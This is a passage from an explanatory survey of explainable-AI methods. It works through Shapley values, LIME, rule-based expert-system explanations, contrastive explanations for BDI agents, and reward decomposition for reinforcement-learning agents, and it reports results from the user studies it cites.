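The second bracket is how much the chance of approval changes when the bank learns input *i*. The first bracket is a weight, which makes the total an average over every order in which the bank could learn the inputs. The calculation for the applicant's long employment has eight rows.

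| Already known | Chance before | Chance after learning employment | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5/16 | 6/16 | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| History | 5/8 | 6/8 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| Income | 1/8 | 2/8 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| Debt | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/12 |
| History, income | 1/4 | 2/4 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| History, debt | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/12 |
| Income, debt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/12 |
| History, income, debt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

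Multiplying each change by its weight and adding the results gives 11/192, or about +0.057, for employment. The same calculation gives −0.318 for income, −0.234 for debt and +0.182 for history. The four values sum to −0.3125.

Employment gets credit only in rows where the bank has not yet learned about the debt, because once the bank knows that the debt is high, employment makes no difference. The bank knew about this applicant's debt when it refused them, so the positive value for employment comes from imagined applicants whose debt might have been low.

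Income gets a larger share than debt for a similar reason, although changing either one would have changed the decision for this applicant. Among the sixteen combinations, high income is enough for anyone with a clean history, but low debt is enough only if they also have long employment. A different background distribution would change all of these numbers.

SHAP variants also differ in how they fill in the inputs that the bank does not yet know. According to Marzouk and colleagues, *baseline* SHAP takes them from one reference case. *Interventional* SHAP draws them from the background regardless of the known inputs, and *conditional* SHAP draws them only from background cases that match the known inputs. The inputs are independent under the uniform background, so interventional and conditional SHAP agree. They would often disagree on real data, for example because people with high incomes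 tend to have longer employment.

### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) also gives each input a number, but gets it by approximation. A program creates many altered versions of the input and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to versions closer to the original. The slopes of this linear model are the attributions.

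The size of the neighbourhood makes a large difference to the result. The loan rule has only sixteen possible input combinations, and using all of them avoids sampling error. The table shows how much the fitted linear model's score rises when each input switches from its unfavourable value to its favourable one.

| Neighbourhood of the refused application | History | Income | Debt | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
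| All sixteen combinations count equally | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Each changed input halves the weight | 0.481 | 0.519 | 0.296 | 0.148 |
| Only the application and its four nearest neighbours count | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Payment history appears to matter most with the widest neighbourhood, although it was never an obstacle for this applicant. The narrowest neighbourhood gives the same answer as the counterfactual explanation. The user of LIME has to choose the width, and nothing in the model determines the right one. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) notes that a linear approximation is accurate only where the boundary between the model's decisions is roughly straight.

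LIME's main advantage is that it works with any classifier, because it only needs to run the model. But it has to draw new samples and fit a new surrogate model for every decision. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) finds that this takes more computation than versions of SHAP designed for particular types of model, such as TreeSHAP for decision trees, and that LIME's results are less stable.

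### Why the answers disagree

For the refused applicant, the methods give the following answers.

| Method | Answer |
|---|---|
| Actual causes | Low income was a cause, and so was high debt. |
| Sufficient reason | Low income and high debt together guarantee a refusal. |
| Counterfactual explanation | High income or low debt would have brought approval. |
| Shapley values | Income −0.318, debt −0.234, history +0.182, employment +0.057 |

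The Shapley values include history and employment, which the sufficient reason leaves out. Both calculations are correct, but the sufficient reason shows what guaranteed this refusal, while the Shapley values show why this applicant's chance was zero when the average was 31%. A clean history does improve an unknown applicant's chances. But the refused applicant asked "Why did you refuse me rather than approve me?", and a positive number for employment is a misleading answer to that question. They might conclude that their long employment had helped, when the rule would have refused them with or without it.

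Attribution methods also disagree. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) describes a 2022 study that applied LIME, SHAP and methods based on gradients (how fast the output changes as each input changes) to the same trained models. The attributions differed substantially, and practitioners had no reliable way to decide which to believe.

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) offers some possible reasons. The researchers grouped people's ages into bins and looked at how this changed the attributions. SHAP's value for age tended to change with the model's predicted probability, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.76, compared with about 0.10 for LIME. One reason may be that Shapley values have to add up to the change in output, whereas LIME's linear model can absorb a general rise or fall in its constant term. Another may be random variation, since LIME's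 results for the same case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's. The experiment could not distinguish between these two explanations.

The problem remains even with a single attribution method, because equally good models can have different attributions. Suppose every past applicant with low debt also had long employment. A simpler rule, which approves anyone with a clean history and either high income or low debt, would have made the same decision about every past applicant. Under this rule, employment has a Shapley value of zero. Past accuracy would give a bank no reason to prefer either rule, but the bank's choice would determine whether employment appears in the explanation.

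### What exact answers cost

The methods above are easy to carry out by hand on the loan rule. For larger models, the amount of computation needed depends on the type of model and the exact result wanted.

Decision trees are the easiest case. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that an algorithm can find every minimal decision-changing set of a tree, but not every sufficient reason, in *polynomial time*, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) lists decision trees and naive Bayes classifiers among the models with efficient methods for formal explanations, and neural networks among those for which scale is still a problem.

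Marzouk and colleagues compare how much computation Shapley values require for different types of model. In the table, "hard" means at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

| Model | Baseline and interventional SHAP | Conditional SHAP, background taken from a dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression or decision tree | Polynomial time | Hard |
| Tree ensemble, explaining a numerical score | Polynomial time | Hard |
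| Tree ensemble, explaining the final class | Hard | Hard |
| Neural network | Hard | Hard or not established |

The difference between a score and a final class matters for lenders. A tree ensemble that predicts credit risk might give an applicant 61 points when the bank requires 65. The bank can feasibly compute exact Shapley values for the score of 61, but perhaps not for the refusal.

Shapley values are hard to compute partly because they require counting. The calculation for the loan rule began by counting how many of the sixteen combinations lead to approval. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) proves that computing Shapley values with a uniform background is as hard as this kind of counting. The paper's exact algorithm for tree ensembles that output a class takes time that grows as a power of the problem's size, with the number of trees as the exponent. That may be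 acceptable for three trees, but real ensembles often have hundreds. Practical tools such as KernelSHAP therefore estimate the values from samples, with no guarantee of how close the estimates are.

For neural networks, finding the smallest sufficient reason is harder than finding one from which no input can be removed. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) explains that it can require exponentially many calls to a verifier, each of which may be slow. The exception is a network that computes a separate score for each input and adds the scores. For such a network, a program can calculate how much each input could weaken the decision if allowed to vary, then release the inputs with the smallest effect first. The number of verifier calls then grows only in proportion to the number of inputs.

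Refaeli and colleagues prove that this advantage disappears in general once even small groups of inputs can interact. The loan rule contains such an interaction, because low debt helps only when employment is long. They still give fast algorithms for networks in which the interacting groups overlap very little, and for a stricter definition of sufficiency that considers the worst case for each group separately. A set of inputs that meets the stricter definition still guarantees the decision, but may include inputs that a smaller sufficient reason would leave out.

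Image classifiers better show the current limits. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) computed explanations for networks that recognise handwritten digits and everyday objects. The larger network had about 230,000 units that could switch on or off. Under the standard definition, one explanation took from about 45 minutes for the smaller network on digits to more than seven hours for the larger one on objects. These explanations guaranteed the decision only against limited changes to the pixels, not against every possible value.

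Even after that effort, the explanations were not very informative. For the larger network and handwritten digits, they contained on average 452 of the 784 pixels in an image. The verifier had not shown that any of these pixels could change the decision, because it ran out of time on every one. De Palma and colleagues propose an alternative definition that separates the pixels for which the verifier found a change of decision from those it could not settle. On average, this gave 207 pixels in the first group and 249 in the second, and took about 74 minutes per image. The averages for this network cover only three images, so they are rough.

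The counterfactual method of Ignatiev and colleagues was much faster, but their neural networks had at most 1,121 adjustable numbers, compared with about 17 million in the larger network that De Palma and colleagues used. The guarantees for the small networks also came with many conditions. On average, a counterfactual changed two inputs and required about 21 others to stay the same, in datasets with 7 to 60 inputs. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) acknowledges that verification does not yet scale to state-of-the-art models. So exact methods are practical for many credit models, but explaining a large language model requires approximations.

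### Using a readable model instead

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that designers should avoid this problem by building models that people can understand in the first place. She thinks trying to explain opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could do serious harm in areas such as criminal justice and healthcare.

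*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) quotes her argument that explanations added afterwards must be wrong, because a completely faithful explanation would be equal to the model. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) reports her complaint that a typical highlighted image shows which parts of an input were relevant but not how the model used them. LIME has the same weakness on the loan rule, since its slopes do not show that low debt must be combined with long employment.

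The argument matters more because, according to Rudin, readable models are not much less accurate than complex ones. For structured data with meaningful inputs, such as income and payment history, she finds little difference in performance between the two. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further and questions whether high-stakes decisions ever need an opaque model. It cites the California wildfires of 2018, when Google replaced the official air quality index with a company's proprietary model.

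A sufficient reason is exactly true of one decision without describing the whole model, so Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong is too broad. The claim is stronger against LIME, whose linear model only approximates the classifier, even for the case it is supposed to explain.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) replies that an explanation of one decision and an account of the whole model are different tools, and each can reveal things the other misses. It recommends testing and improving such explanations instead of abandoning them. It also points out that human experts often explain their judgements after making them, and we do not usually stop listening to them because of it. The comparison is fair, but it gives limited support to current methods. A doctor's explanation can also be a rationalisation, the same fault that critics complain of in explanations for medical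 AI. Some methods have produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models.

Even when a model is readable, its explanations have to be computed. Suppose the bank writes its rule as a decision tree that tests history, income, employment and debt, in that order. The refused applicant's path through the tree includes all four inputs, although the refusal did not depend on the clean history or long employment. To get an explanation, the bank still needs to drop those two inputs, but with a readable model it can do so quickly and check the result.

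In lending, Rudin has the better argument. The inputs are few and meaningful, and a bank that can get the same accuracy from a readable model gains little from an opaque one. Her advice is harder to follow for images and text, where the raw inputs are pixels or words that mean little on their own. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) tries to extend the approach to language models by building the means of explanation into their training. It argues that ordinary training rewards only good predictions, so nothing ensures that a model's internal workings will match any explanation researchers later extract from them.

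## Explaining agents that act on explicit goals and beliefs

The loan rule has inputs but no goals, so an explainer can explain its refusals only by citing causes. If an agent pursues goals, the explainer can cite those too. When a delivery drone turns back halfway, the explanation can cite its low battery and its goal of recharging, much as a driver would explain stopping for petrol. Some agents store their goals and beliefs as explicit data, so an explainer can look up the reasons for an action instead of estimating them.

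### How people explain intentional action

According to the psychologist Bertram Malle (2000), in *F.EX A Coding Scheme for Folk Explanations of Behavior*, the form of an everyday explanation of behaviour depends on whether the explainer thinks the behaviour was intentional. If Anne yawns in a lecture because she slept badly, people give a *cause*, as they would for any physical event. If she walks out, they usually give a *reason*, meaning something she took into account when she decided to leave.

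The same words can express a reason or only a cause. Malle, Knobe and Nelson (2007), in *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior*, compare two uses of "because she wanted to do well". If Anne studied all night because she wanted to do well, the desire was her reason for studying. If she was nervous about her results because she wanted to do well, the desire was only a cause, since she did not choose to be nervous.

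Malle divides reasons into desires, beliefs and valuings. Desires can be fulfilled and beliefs can be true or false, but neither applies to *valuings*, such as liking the music or disliking an offer. People also sometimes explain intentional actions without giving a reason, by citing the *causal history* of the reasons, such as the person's character or upbringing, or an *enabling factor* that made the action possible.

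| What the explanation cites | Example |
|---|---|
| Desire | "I wanted to avoid a default." |
| Belief | "I thought the debt was too high for that income." |
| Valuing | "I dislike lending to people who already owe a lot." |
| Causal history | "He trained at a very cautious branch." |
| Enabling factor | "One officer can refuse a loan without a second signature." |

Malle tells these apart with two questions. He first asks whether the factor explains only how the action succeeded, and not why the person intended it. If so, it is an enabling factor. If not, he then asks whether the person had it in mind when deciding. The officer did not think "I trained at a cautious branch, therefore I should refuse", so the training belongs to the causal history. A reason must be something the person had in mind and saw as reasonable grounds for acting.

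People explain their own actions differently from other people's. In one study by Malle and colleagues, 139 students recalled the last time they had tried to explain something they had done or experienced, and the last time they had tried to explain somebody else's behaviour. They gave an average of 1.31 reasons and 0.62 causal histories for their own intentional actions, compared with 0.70 reasons and 1.14 causal histories for other people's. When they gave reasons, they cited more beliefs for themselves and more desires for others. Malle and colleagues suggest that observers find beliefs harder to infer, because beliefs often depend on details of the situation that only the person acting has noticed.

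When an agent records its beliefs, an explainer has the kind of access to the agent's reasons that people have to their own. The wording of the explanation can still mislead, however. "She turned on the sprinkler because the plants were dry" suggests that the speaker agrees that they were dry, whereas "because she thought the plants were dry" leaves room for doubt. If a robot's sensor wrongly reports dry soil, "I watered the plants because they were dry" would give the robot's actual reason but misinform the listener about the plants. The robot could avoid this by saying "because my sensor reported dry soil."

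### MYCIN and the missing justifications

The first programs to explain their own reasoning had rules and goals but no model of how people explain. The best known is MYCIN, an expert system that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating bacterial infections. Scott, Clancey and colleagues argue in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that both experts and non-experts are more likely to accept such a program if it can explain its actions.

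MYCIN worked backwards. To reach a conclusion, it looked for rules that could establish it, then checked the conditions of those rules, asking the doctor for facts it did not have. The bank could write its loan rule in the same style:

- Rule 1: if the history is clean and the finances are sound, approve.
- Rule 2: if the income is high, the finances are sound.
- Rule 3: if the debt is low and the employment is long, the finances are sound.

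Suppose the program is processing the loan application of Ana, the colleague who got a loan despite her low income. It starts with rule 1 and has to establish whether her finances are sound. Rule 2 fails, so it tries rule 3 and asks whether her debt is low. If Ana types WHY, the program prints rule 3, which it is trying to apply. If she types WHY again, it prints rule 1, which is why it is checking her finances. Once it has approved her loan, she can type HOW to see which rules led to the approval and which of her data satisfied them.

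These answers are faithful because the program prints the rules it actually used. They were also easy to produce, and almost all commercial expert-system software adopted the method. But a trace of the rules doesn't show why anyone should believe them.

William Clancey, who worked on MYCIN's explanations, traced his doubts to a rule against giving tetracycline, an antibiotic, to young children. The drug can permanently stain teeth that are still growing, and doctors consider that harm worth avoiding. None of this was in the rule, so a user who asked WHY could only get the rule itself. Only a doctor who knows about the teeth can judge when to break the rule, for example if a child has a life-threatening infection and no other drug will work.

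Clancey noticed the gap when he built a program to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules and found that the existing explanations helped them very little. His critique, *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, argues that designers should make three kinds of knowledge explicit. *Support* knowledge justifies a rule, as the facts about teeth do. *Structural* knowledge describes how findings and diseases are related. *Strategic* knowledge determines the order of the program's steps. One MYCIN rule checked that the patient was over 17 before it asked about alcoholism. The age check stopped the program from asking whether a child was an alcoholic, but in a printed trace it looked like any other medical criterion in the rule.

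Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) tried adding the missing knowledge to the rules. Their prototype reasoned from rules that encoded causal links. It used each item's complexity and importance to choose explanations suitable for the user.

The computer scientist William Swartout proposed a more thorough remedy. He noted that programmers use the knowledge needed to justify a program when they write it, but that this knowledge does not appear in the finished code. His system, XPLAIN, therefore wrote the program itself and recorded how it did so. It started with a *domain model* of medical facts and *domain principles*, which are general methods for achieving goals. It used these to write a program that gave advice on digitalis, a heart drug that is dangerous in high doses.

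Suppose a doctor asks why the adviser needs the patient's calcium level. A rule trace could show only that the adviser lowers the dose if calcium is high. XPLAIN could use the rule's derivation to explain that high calcium and digitalis both make the heart more likely to beat abnormally, so together they could be fatal. For the loan rule, a similar record might explain why low debt counts only alongside long employment.

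Such a record is only as accurate as the knowledge that went into it. If the bank is wrong that people with long employment repay more reliably, an XPLAIN-style record would repeat the mistake. Clancey (1993) recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* that in the 1970s he and his colleagues thought of these explanations as objective proof that a rule was correct. He later saw them as *design rationales*, which help people understand why somebody wrote a rule and how to improve it, but do not prove it correct.

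### Reading reasons off a goal-plan tree

The *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) architecture draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of human planning and organises an agent around concepts similar to Malle's. A BDI agent stores facts about its surroundings as beliefs, its goals as desires, and the plans it has committed to as intentions. These terms are names for data structures and do not imply that the agent has a mind.

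Maaike Harbers and colleagues developed an early way to explain such agents. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) describes the method, which logs the agent's past beliefs, goals and actions. When somebody asks about an action, it uses fixed patterns to select some of those beliefs and goals as the explanation. The method was used in training, where learners could find out that they had misjudged what a simulated character believed. In 2021, Michael Winikoff and colleagues replaced these patterns with a general algorithm based on Malle's categories, and Winikoff extended it to contrastive questions in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026).

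The algorithm needs a *goal-plan tree*, which shows the ways an agent can achieve a goal. Winikoff's example is an agent that has to get coffee:

- Get coffee (choose one)
  - Get kitchen coffee, if a staff card is available (do in order)
    - Get a staff card (choose one)
      - Get own card, if the agent has one
      - Get a colleague's card, if one is available
    - Go to the kitchen
    - Get the coffee
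  - Get office coffee, if Ann is in her office (do in order)
    - Go to Ann's office
    - Get a coffee pod
    - Get the coffee
  - Get shop coffee, if the agent has money (do in order)
    - Go to the shop
    - Pay
    - Get the coffee

Kitchen coffee is free but poor, Ann's is free and decent, and the shop's is good but expensive.

Each goal in a tree is one of five types, and the type determines what the explanation includes about the options the agent did not take.

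| Type | What the agent does | What the explanation says about other options |
|---|---|---|
| *all* | Carries out every child, in any order | Nothing |
| *seq* | Carries out every child in a fixed order | Nothing |
| *one* | Chooses one child | Which were unavailable, and which it could have taken but ranked lower |
| *sone* | Takes the first available child in a fixed order | Why the earlier options were unavailable |
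| *xone* | Takes the only child that can be available | Nothing |

Suppose the agent gets its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. A colleague's card was also available, and the agent had money, but Ann was out. Someone then asks, "Why did you get your own card?" The algorithm collects the reasons in four steps.

1. *Find the desires.* List the goals above the action in the tree, leaving out those that are choices between options. "I want kitchen coffee" is more informative than "I want coffee", so only kitchen coffee goes in.
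2. *Find the beliefs that made the action possible.* These are the preconditions of this action and of earlier actions, plus any conditions on the action or on the goals above it. The agent had its own card, and a staff card was available. The algorithm drops any precondition that an earlier step in the plan achieved. An explanation of getting shop coffee would not mention being at the shop, because going there was part of the plan.
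3. *Find the beliefs that ruled out other options.* At each free choice above the action, list the conditions that failed. Ann was not in her office.
4. *Find the valuings.* At each free choice, list the options that were available but not taken. The agent preferred its own card to a colleague's, and kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

The result has six factors: one desire, three beliefs and two valuings. Some of the beliefs from step 2 resemble Malle's enabling factors, since they made the action possible. But the agent checks these conditions when it selects a plan, so it is fair to treat them as reasons.

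The valuings are less reliable, because the algorithm infers them from the choice. If the agent could have gone to the shop but went to the kitchen instead, the algorithm infers that it preferred the kitchen. But some agent platforms simply choose the first listed plan whose conditions hold. If a programmer labels such a choice *one* instead of *sone*, the explanation will include a preference that did not affect the decision.

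A valuing also doesn't include the reason for the preference. "I prefer kitchen coffee to shop coffee" leaves out that the kitchen coffee is free, much as MYCIN's tetracycline rule left out the drug's effect on teeth. Winikoff notes that programmers can add the effects of each option to the tree, so that the explanation can include why the agent preferred one of them.

### Adding a foil

Somebody who asks "Why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?" takes for granted that the agent wanted kitchen coffee. Winikoff uses the foil to filter the full explanation. The algorithm finds the lowest point in the tree where the paths to the fact and the foil separate, here the choice of card, and removes the factors that belong to goals above it. It also removes the preconditions of earlier actions. The justification, which comes from the philosopher Paul Grice's work on conversation, is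 that somebody who asks about this action was presumably not surprised by the earlier ones.

For the choice of card, the filter removes the desire for kitchen coffee, the availability of a staff card, Ann's absence and the preference over shop coffee. The remaining factors are that the agent had its own card and preferred it to a colleague's.

This works well only if the foil is close to the fact in the tree. Suppose the person asks, "Why did you get your own card instead of going to the shop?" The two paths separate at the top of the tree, so the filter removes nothing and the answer includes all six factors. Two of them, Ann's absence and the preference over a colleague's card, have nothing to do with the shop, so they are irrelevant by Lipton's standard for contrastive explanations. The algorithm removes reasons above the point where the paths separate, but it can leave in other reasons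 that don't distinguish the fact from the foil.

If nobody states the foil, the algorithm considers every *valid foil* and keeps any factor that belongs in the answer for at least one of them. Ideally, a valid foil would be any action the agent could have taken but did not. Checking this would mean exploring every possible course of action, so Winikoff uses a simpler test. The fact and the foil must lie on different branches of the same choice, and each must be a possible first action on its branch. Getting a colleague's card and going to the shop both pass, but getting a coffee pod fails because the agent would first have to go to Ann's office.

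For the coffee agent, this cautious approach does not shorten the explanation. Going to the shop is a valid foil and brings back all six factors, so the answer to "Why did you get your own card?" is still the full explanation. The test can also be too strict. Going to the kitchen has no valid foil, because the agent had already committed to the kitchen when it got the card. But somebody who did not see it get the card could sensibly ask why it went to the kitchen instead of the shop.

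### How much shorter the answers are

Winikoff measured how much shorter contrastive explanations are than full ones, using 1,000 randomly generated trees. Each tree had at least 20 nodes and at most five levels, with two to five children for each goal. Winikoff chose these settings to resemble a 22-node tree that other researchers had written for a pancake-making robot. For every action in each tree, a program compared the length of the full explanation with that of the contrastive explanation for each valid foil.

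Once full explanations exceeded about ten factors, the median length of contrastive explanations stayed roughly constant as the full ones grew. Contrastive explanations were also much shorter than full ones for two trees from a programming competition, one for a lift controller and one for a delivery system. A full explanation grows with the number of goals above the action and actions before it, and a foil lets the explanation omit many of them.

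The experiment counted factors but did not check whether listeners needed the removed ones. It also treated every valid foil equally, although people probably ask about some much more often than others. It therefore shows that contrastive explanations are shorter in typical trees, but not that they are better.

### Running the alternative

An explainer can read an answer off a tree only if somebody has written the tree. For an agent that plans by searching for the best solution, the explainer can instead force the foil to happen and see what goes wrong. Merhout and Inclezan (2026) do this in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* for a program that schedules nurses. The program has 20 policies, such as not understaffing a shift and respecting each nurse's preferences, and incurs a penalty when it breaks one.

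A manager might ask why Zelda had 3 February off. The explainer adds a constraint that she must work that day, runs the scheduler again, and looks up the policies that the new schedule breaks. The new schedule breaks the policy that Zelda's days off should start on a Saturday, so the explainer gives that policy as the answer.

The method is less reliable when the search is hard. The scheduler could not finish looking for an alternative when asked why Howard did not have the day shift on 8 February. The explainer stopped it after five seconds and used the latest schedule it had found, which gave another nurse, Yanni, the wrong shift. The explainer then reported that every possible schedule with Howard on the day shift would break policies, which an unfinished search cannot establish. The only caveat, in a note at the end, is that other schedules might break different policies, and it omits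 the possibility that one might break none.

Merhout and Inclezan showed both explanations to 12 people. Nine found each one clear on first reading, but three wanted more information about Zelda and five wanted more about Howard. The sample is too small to show much more than that the explanations were readable.

### What people made of the explanations

Winikoff also tested his explanations on people recruited online. He discarded 30 of the 161 responses for failed attention checks and another 27 for inconsistent answers about trust, leaving 104. Participants read three scenarios about the pancake robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group received full explanations, another contrastive ones, and a third none. At the end, everyone saw both kinds of explanation for each scenario and said which they preferred.

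| Scenario | Action | Contrastive explanation, in brief | Preferred explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robot takes ingredients from the cupboard | All the ingredients are at home | Contrastive |
| 2 | Robot mixes by hand | It has no mixer | Contrastive |
| 3 | Robot flips a pancake with a spatula | It has a spatula | Full |
| 4 | Drone flies towards a charging station | It was not at the station | Full |
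| 5 | Drone hands over supplies | It has arrived with supplies it has not yet delivered | No significant preference |
| 6 | Drone flies towards the depot | It has no supplies and is not at the depot | No significant preference |

Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones for both the robot (p = 0.009) and the drone (p = 0.042). The size of the difference is less certain because the paper lists the median trust scores for full explanations in opposite orders in two places. Either way, the difference is between a third and two-thirds of a point on a five-point scale.

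The other benefits were inconsistent. Participants who received contrastive explanations were more confident that the system had acted correctly in scenarios 1 and 2, but felt they understood it better only in scenario 2. They did not rate the explanations as better or the level of detail as more suitable. Several of the positive results were only just significant, and with so many separate tests, some could be due to chance.

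Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In scenarios 3 and 4, participants who read the full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than those who read none. Winikoff suggests that the explanations may have been too long or too complex. Length alone does not account for the result, because the full explanations in scenarios 3 and 4 listed only four factors each, while those in scenarios 5 and 6 listed about seven and did not lower confidence significantly.

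The full explanations might have done better if they had been better written. Software generated the explanations, and Winikoff put them into English by hand, keeping close to the list of factors. In scenario 1, the robot stated that it had not collected the ingredients, that it had not collected everything it needed, and that it wanted to collect everything it needed. In scenarios 5 and 6, the drone's job was to deliver supplies, but the full explanation cited a task to guide the first responder. A reader could easily take this for an error, which may have lowered trust in the drone among people who received full explanations.

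The systems behaved sensibly in every scenario, so more trust was appropriate. The experiment cannot show whether contrastive explanations would also increase trust in a system that was making mistakes.

### When the foil is the wrong one

Winikoff suggests a plausible reason why people preferred the full explanation in scenario 3. The algorithm used tossing the pancake in the air as the foil, so its filtered explanation was that the robot had a spatula. Many readers were probably wondering why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment instead of leaving it to cook. The full explanation included the answer, that the first side was ready, but the filter had removed it from the shorter version.

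Scenario 4 fits the same account. The drone had accepted a request to guide a rescuer but flew towards a charging station instead. The contrastive explanation was that it flew towards the station instead of charging because it was not at the station. That is true, but anyone wondering why the drone had not gone to the rescuer needed to know that its battery was low, which only the full explanation mentioned. People preferred the full explanation even though the contrastive one stated its foil. Stating the foil lets readers notice that the explainer has answered a different question, but they still don't get the answer they wanted.

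The mismatch explains why people preferred the full explanations in scenarios 3 and 4, but not why those same explanations lowered confidence compared with giving none. Participants seem to have preferred the full version when they saw the two side by side, even though reading it on its own had made others doubt the system.

Winikoff recommends letting users state the foil. An explainer that has to guess should probably start with what the agent was supposed to be doing. In scenario 4, for example, the drone had just accepted a request to guide somebody, so going to the rescuer was a more likely foil than charging at a station it had not reached.

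## Explaining agents trained by reinforcement learning

An explainer could give the coffee agent's reasons because a programmer had written its goals into a tree. In *reinforcement learning*, nobody writes such a tree. The agent tries actions, receives a score for the results, and gradually changes its behaviour to score higher. Training produces a way of choosing actions, usually a neural network, but no record of reasons that an explainer could look up.

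- The *reward* is the number the agent receives after each action, according to a formula its designers wrote.
- The *policy* is the mapping from each state of the environment to an action.
- The *Q-value* of an action is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards.

Many agents take the action with the highest Q-value. "Because it had the highest Q-value" is therefore a faithful but almost useless answer to any question about why they took an action.

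An agent's action can be hard to explain because it may be right only because of what happens many steps later. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, give the example of a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.95. The Q-values are close, at 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down, and don't show how the routes differ. Towers and colleagues therefore train the network to predict the discounted reward at each coming step. It predicts 0, 0, 0, 0 and 3.26 for up, and 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81 for down. An explainer can then say that both routes give four points in total, but the lower one starts giving them sooner.

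*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and groups their methods by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of steps or a single action. Some methods make the policy itself readable, for example by training a decision tree. But a readable policy may show only that a drone turns back when its battery is below 20% and leave out the purpose of turning back, just as MYCIN's rule about tetracycline left out its purpose.

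### Splitting the Q-value by type of reward

Most reward formulas add up rewards for things designers want and penalties for things they want to avoid. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues) trains the agent to predict each type of reward separately. These predictions add up to the ordinary Q-value, and an explainer can compare them for the chosen action and a rejected one.

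Suppose a delivery drone with a low battery turns back to recharge, and someone asks why it didn't fly on to the customer. Its designers reward deliveries and penalise crashes, battery wear, noise and delay.

| Type of reward | Turn back | Fly on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 5.0 | 9.5 | −4.5 |
| Crash | −1.0 | −5.0 | +4.0 |
| Battery wear | −1.0 | −3.0 | +2.0 |
| Noise | −1.0 | −2.0 | +1.0 |
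| Delay | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Q-value | 1.0 | −1.0 | +2.0 |

Positive differences are reasons to turn back, and negative ones are reasons to fly on. An agent with a dozen types of reward would produce a long list of reasons, so Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten it to a *minimal sufficient explanation*.

1. Add up the disadvantages of turning back. Delivery and delay come to 5.
2. Add up the advantages, largest first, until they exceed that total. The crash advantage of 4 is too small, but adding battery wear brings it to 6.
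3. Remove the smallest advantage used in step 2, which leaves 4. Then find the fewest disadvantages that outweigh the remainder. Delivery is enough, at 4.5.

The drone can then explain, "I turned back because a lower risk of crashing and less battery wear together outweighed the worse prospects for the delivery." The explanation includes battery wear because, as step 3 shows, the lower crash risk alone would not have outweighed the worse delivery prospects. It leaves out noise and delay.

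*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example from the Atari game Gopher. Moving left had a higher Q-value than moving left while firing (1.565 against 1.216). Its value was 0.396 higher for the gopher reward and 0.047 lower for the ground reward.

These preferences are better founded than the valuings in Winikoff's explanations. His algorithm infers the valuings from the choice, whereas this agent chose by adding up the same numbers that the explanation cites. Those numbers are still predictions, however, and some training methods produce inaccurate ones.

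### When the parts mislead

An older method, *hybrid reward architecture* (HRA), trains each part as if the agent would pursue only that part's type of reward from then on. Juozapaitis and colleagues tried it in a grid with cliffs, gold and treasure. One step below the treasure, the agent kept moving sideways into a wall until time ran out. It did so because one part predicted that the agent would still collect the treasure after moving sideways, and another predicted that it would still collect the gold. Taking the treasure ended the game, so the predictions for that action included no gold.

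Their own method updates every part using the action that is best overall. They prove that the parts converge to the correct values when the agent stores them in a table. They have no such proof for neural networks, but in the grid the values came close to the correct ones.

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) uses HRA and checks that splitting the reward does not harm learning. This check does not establish that the explanations are accurate, because an agent can perform well even when HRA's parts describe it wrongly.

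Correct parts can help developers find faults. In a simulated moon landing, Juozapaitis and colleagues discovered that penalties for crashing hardly affected their agents' decisions. The agents were mostly following *shaping rewards*, extra points that designers add to speed up learning, such as those for getting closer to the landing pad.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested the method on 124 people without AI training. Participants watched an agent choose which of four objects to attack in a simple strategy game. One group saw bars for each type of reward, another saw *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of the input that most affected the predictions, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Only the group that saw both described the agent's decision-making significantly better than the group that saw neither.

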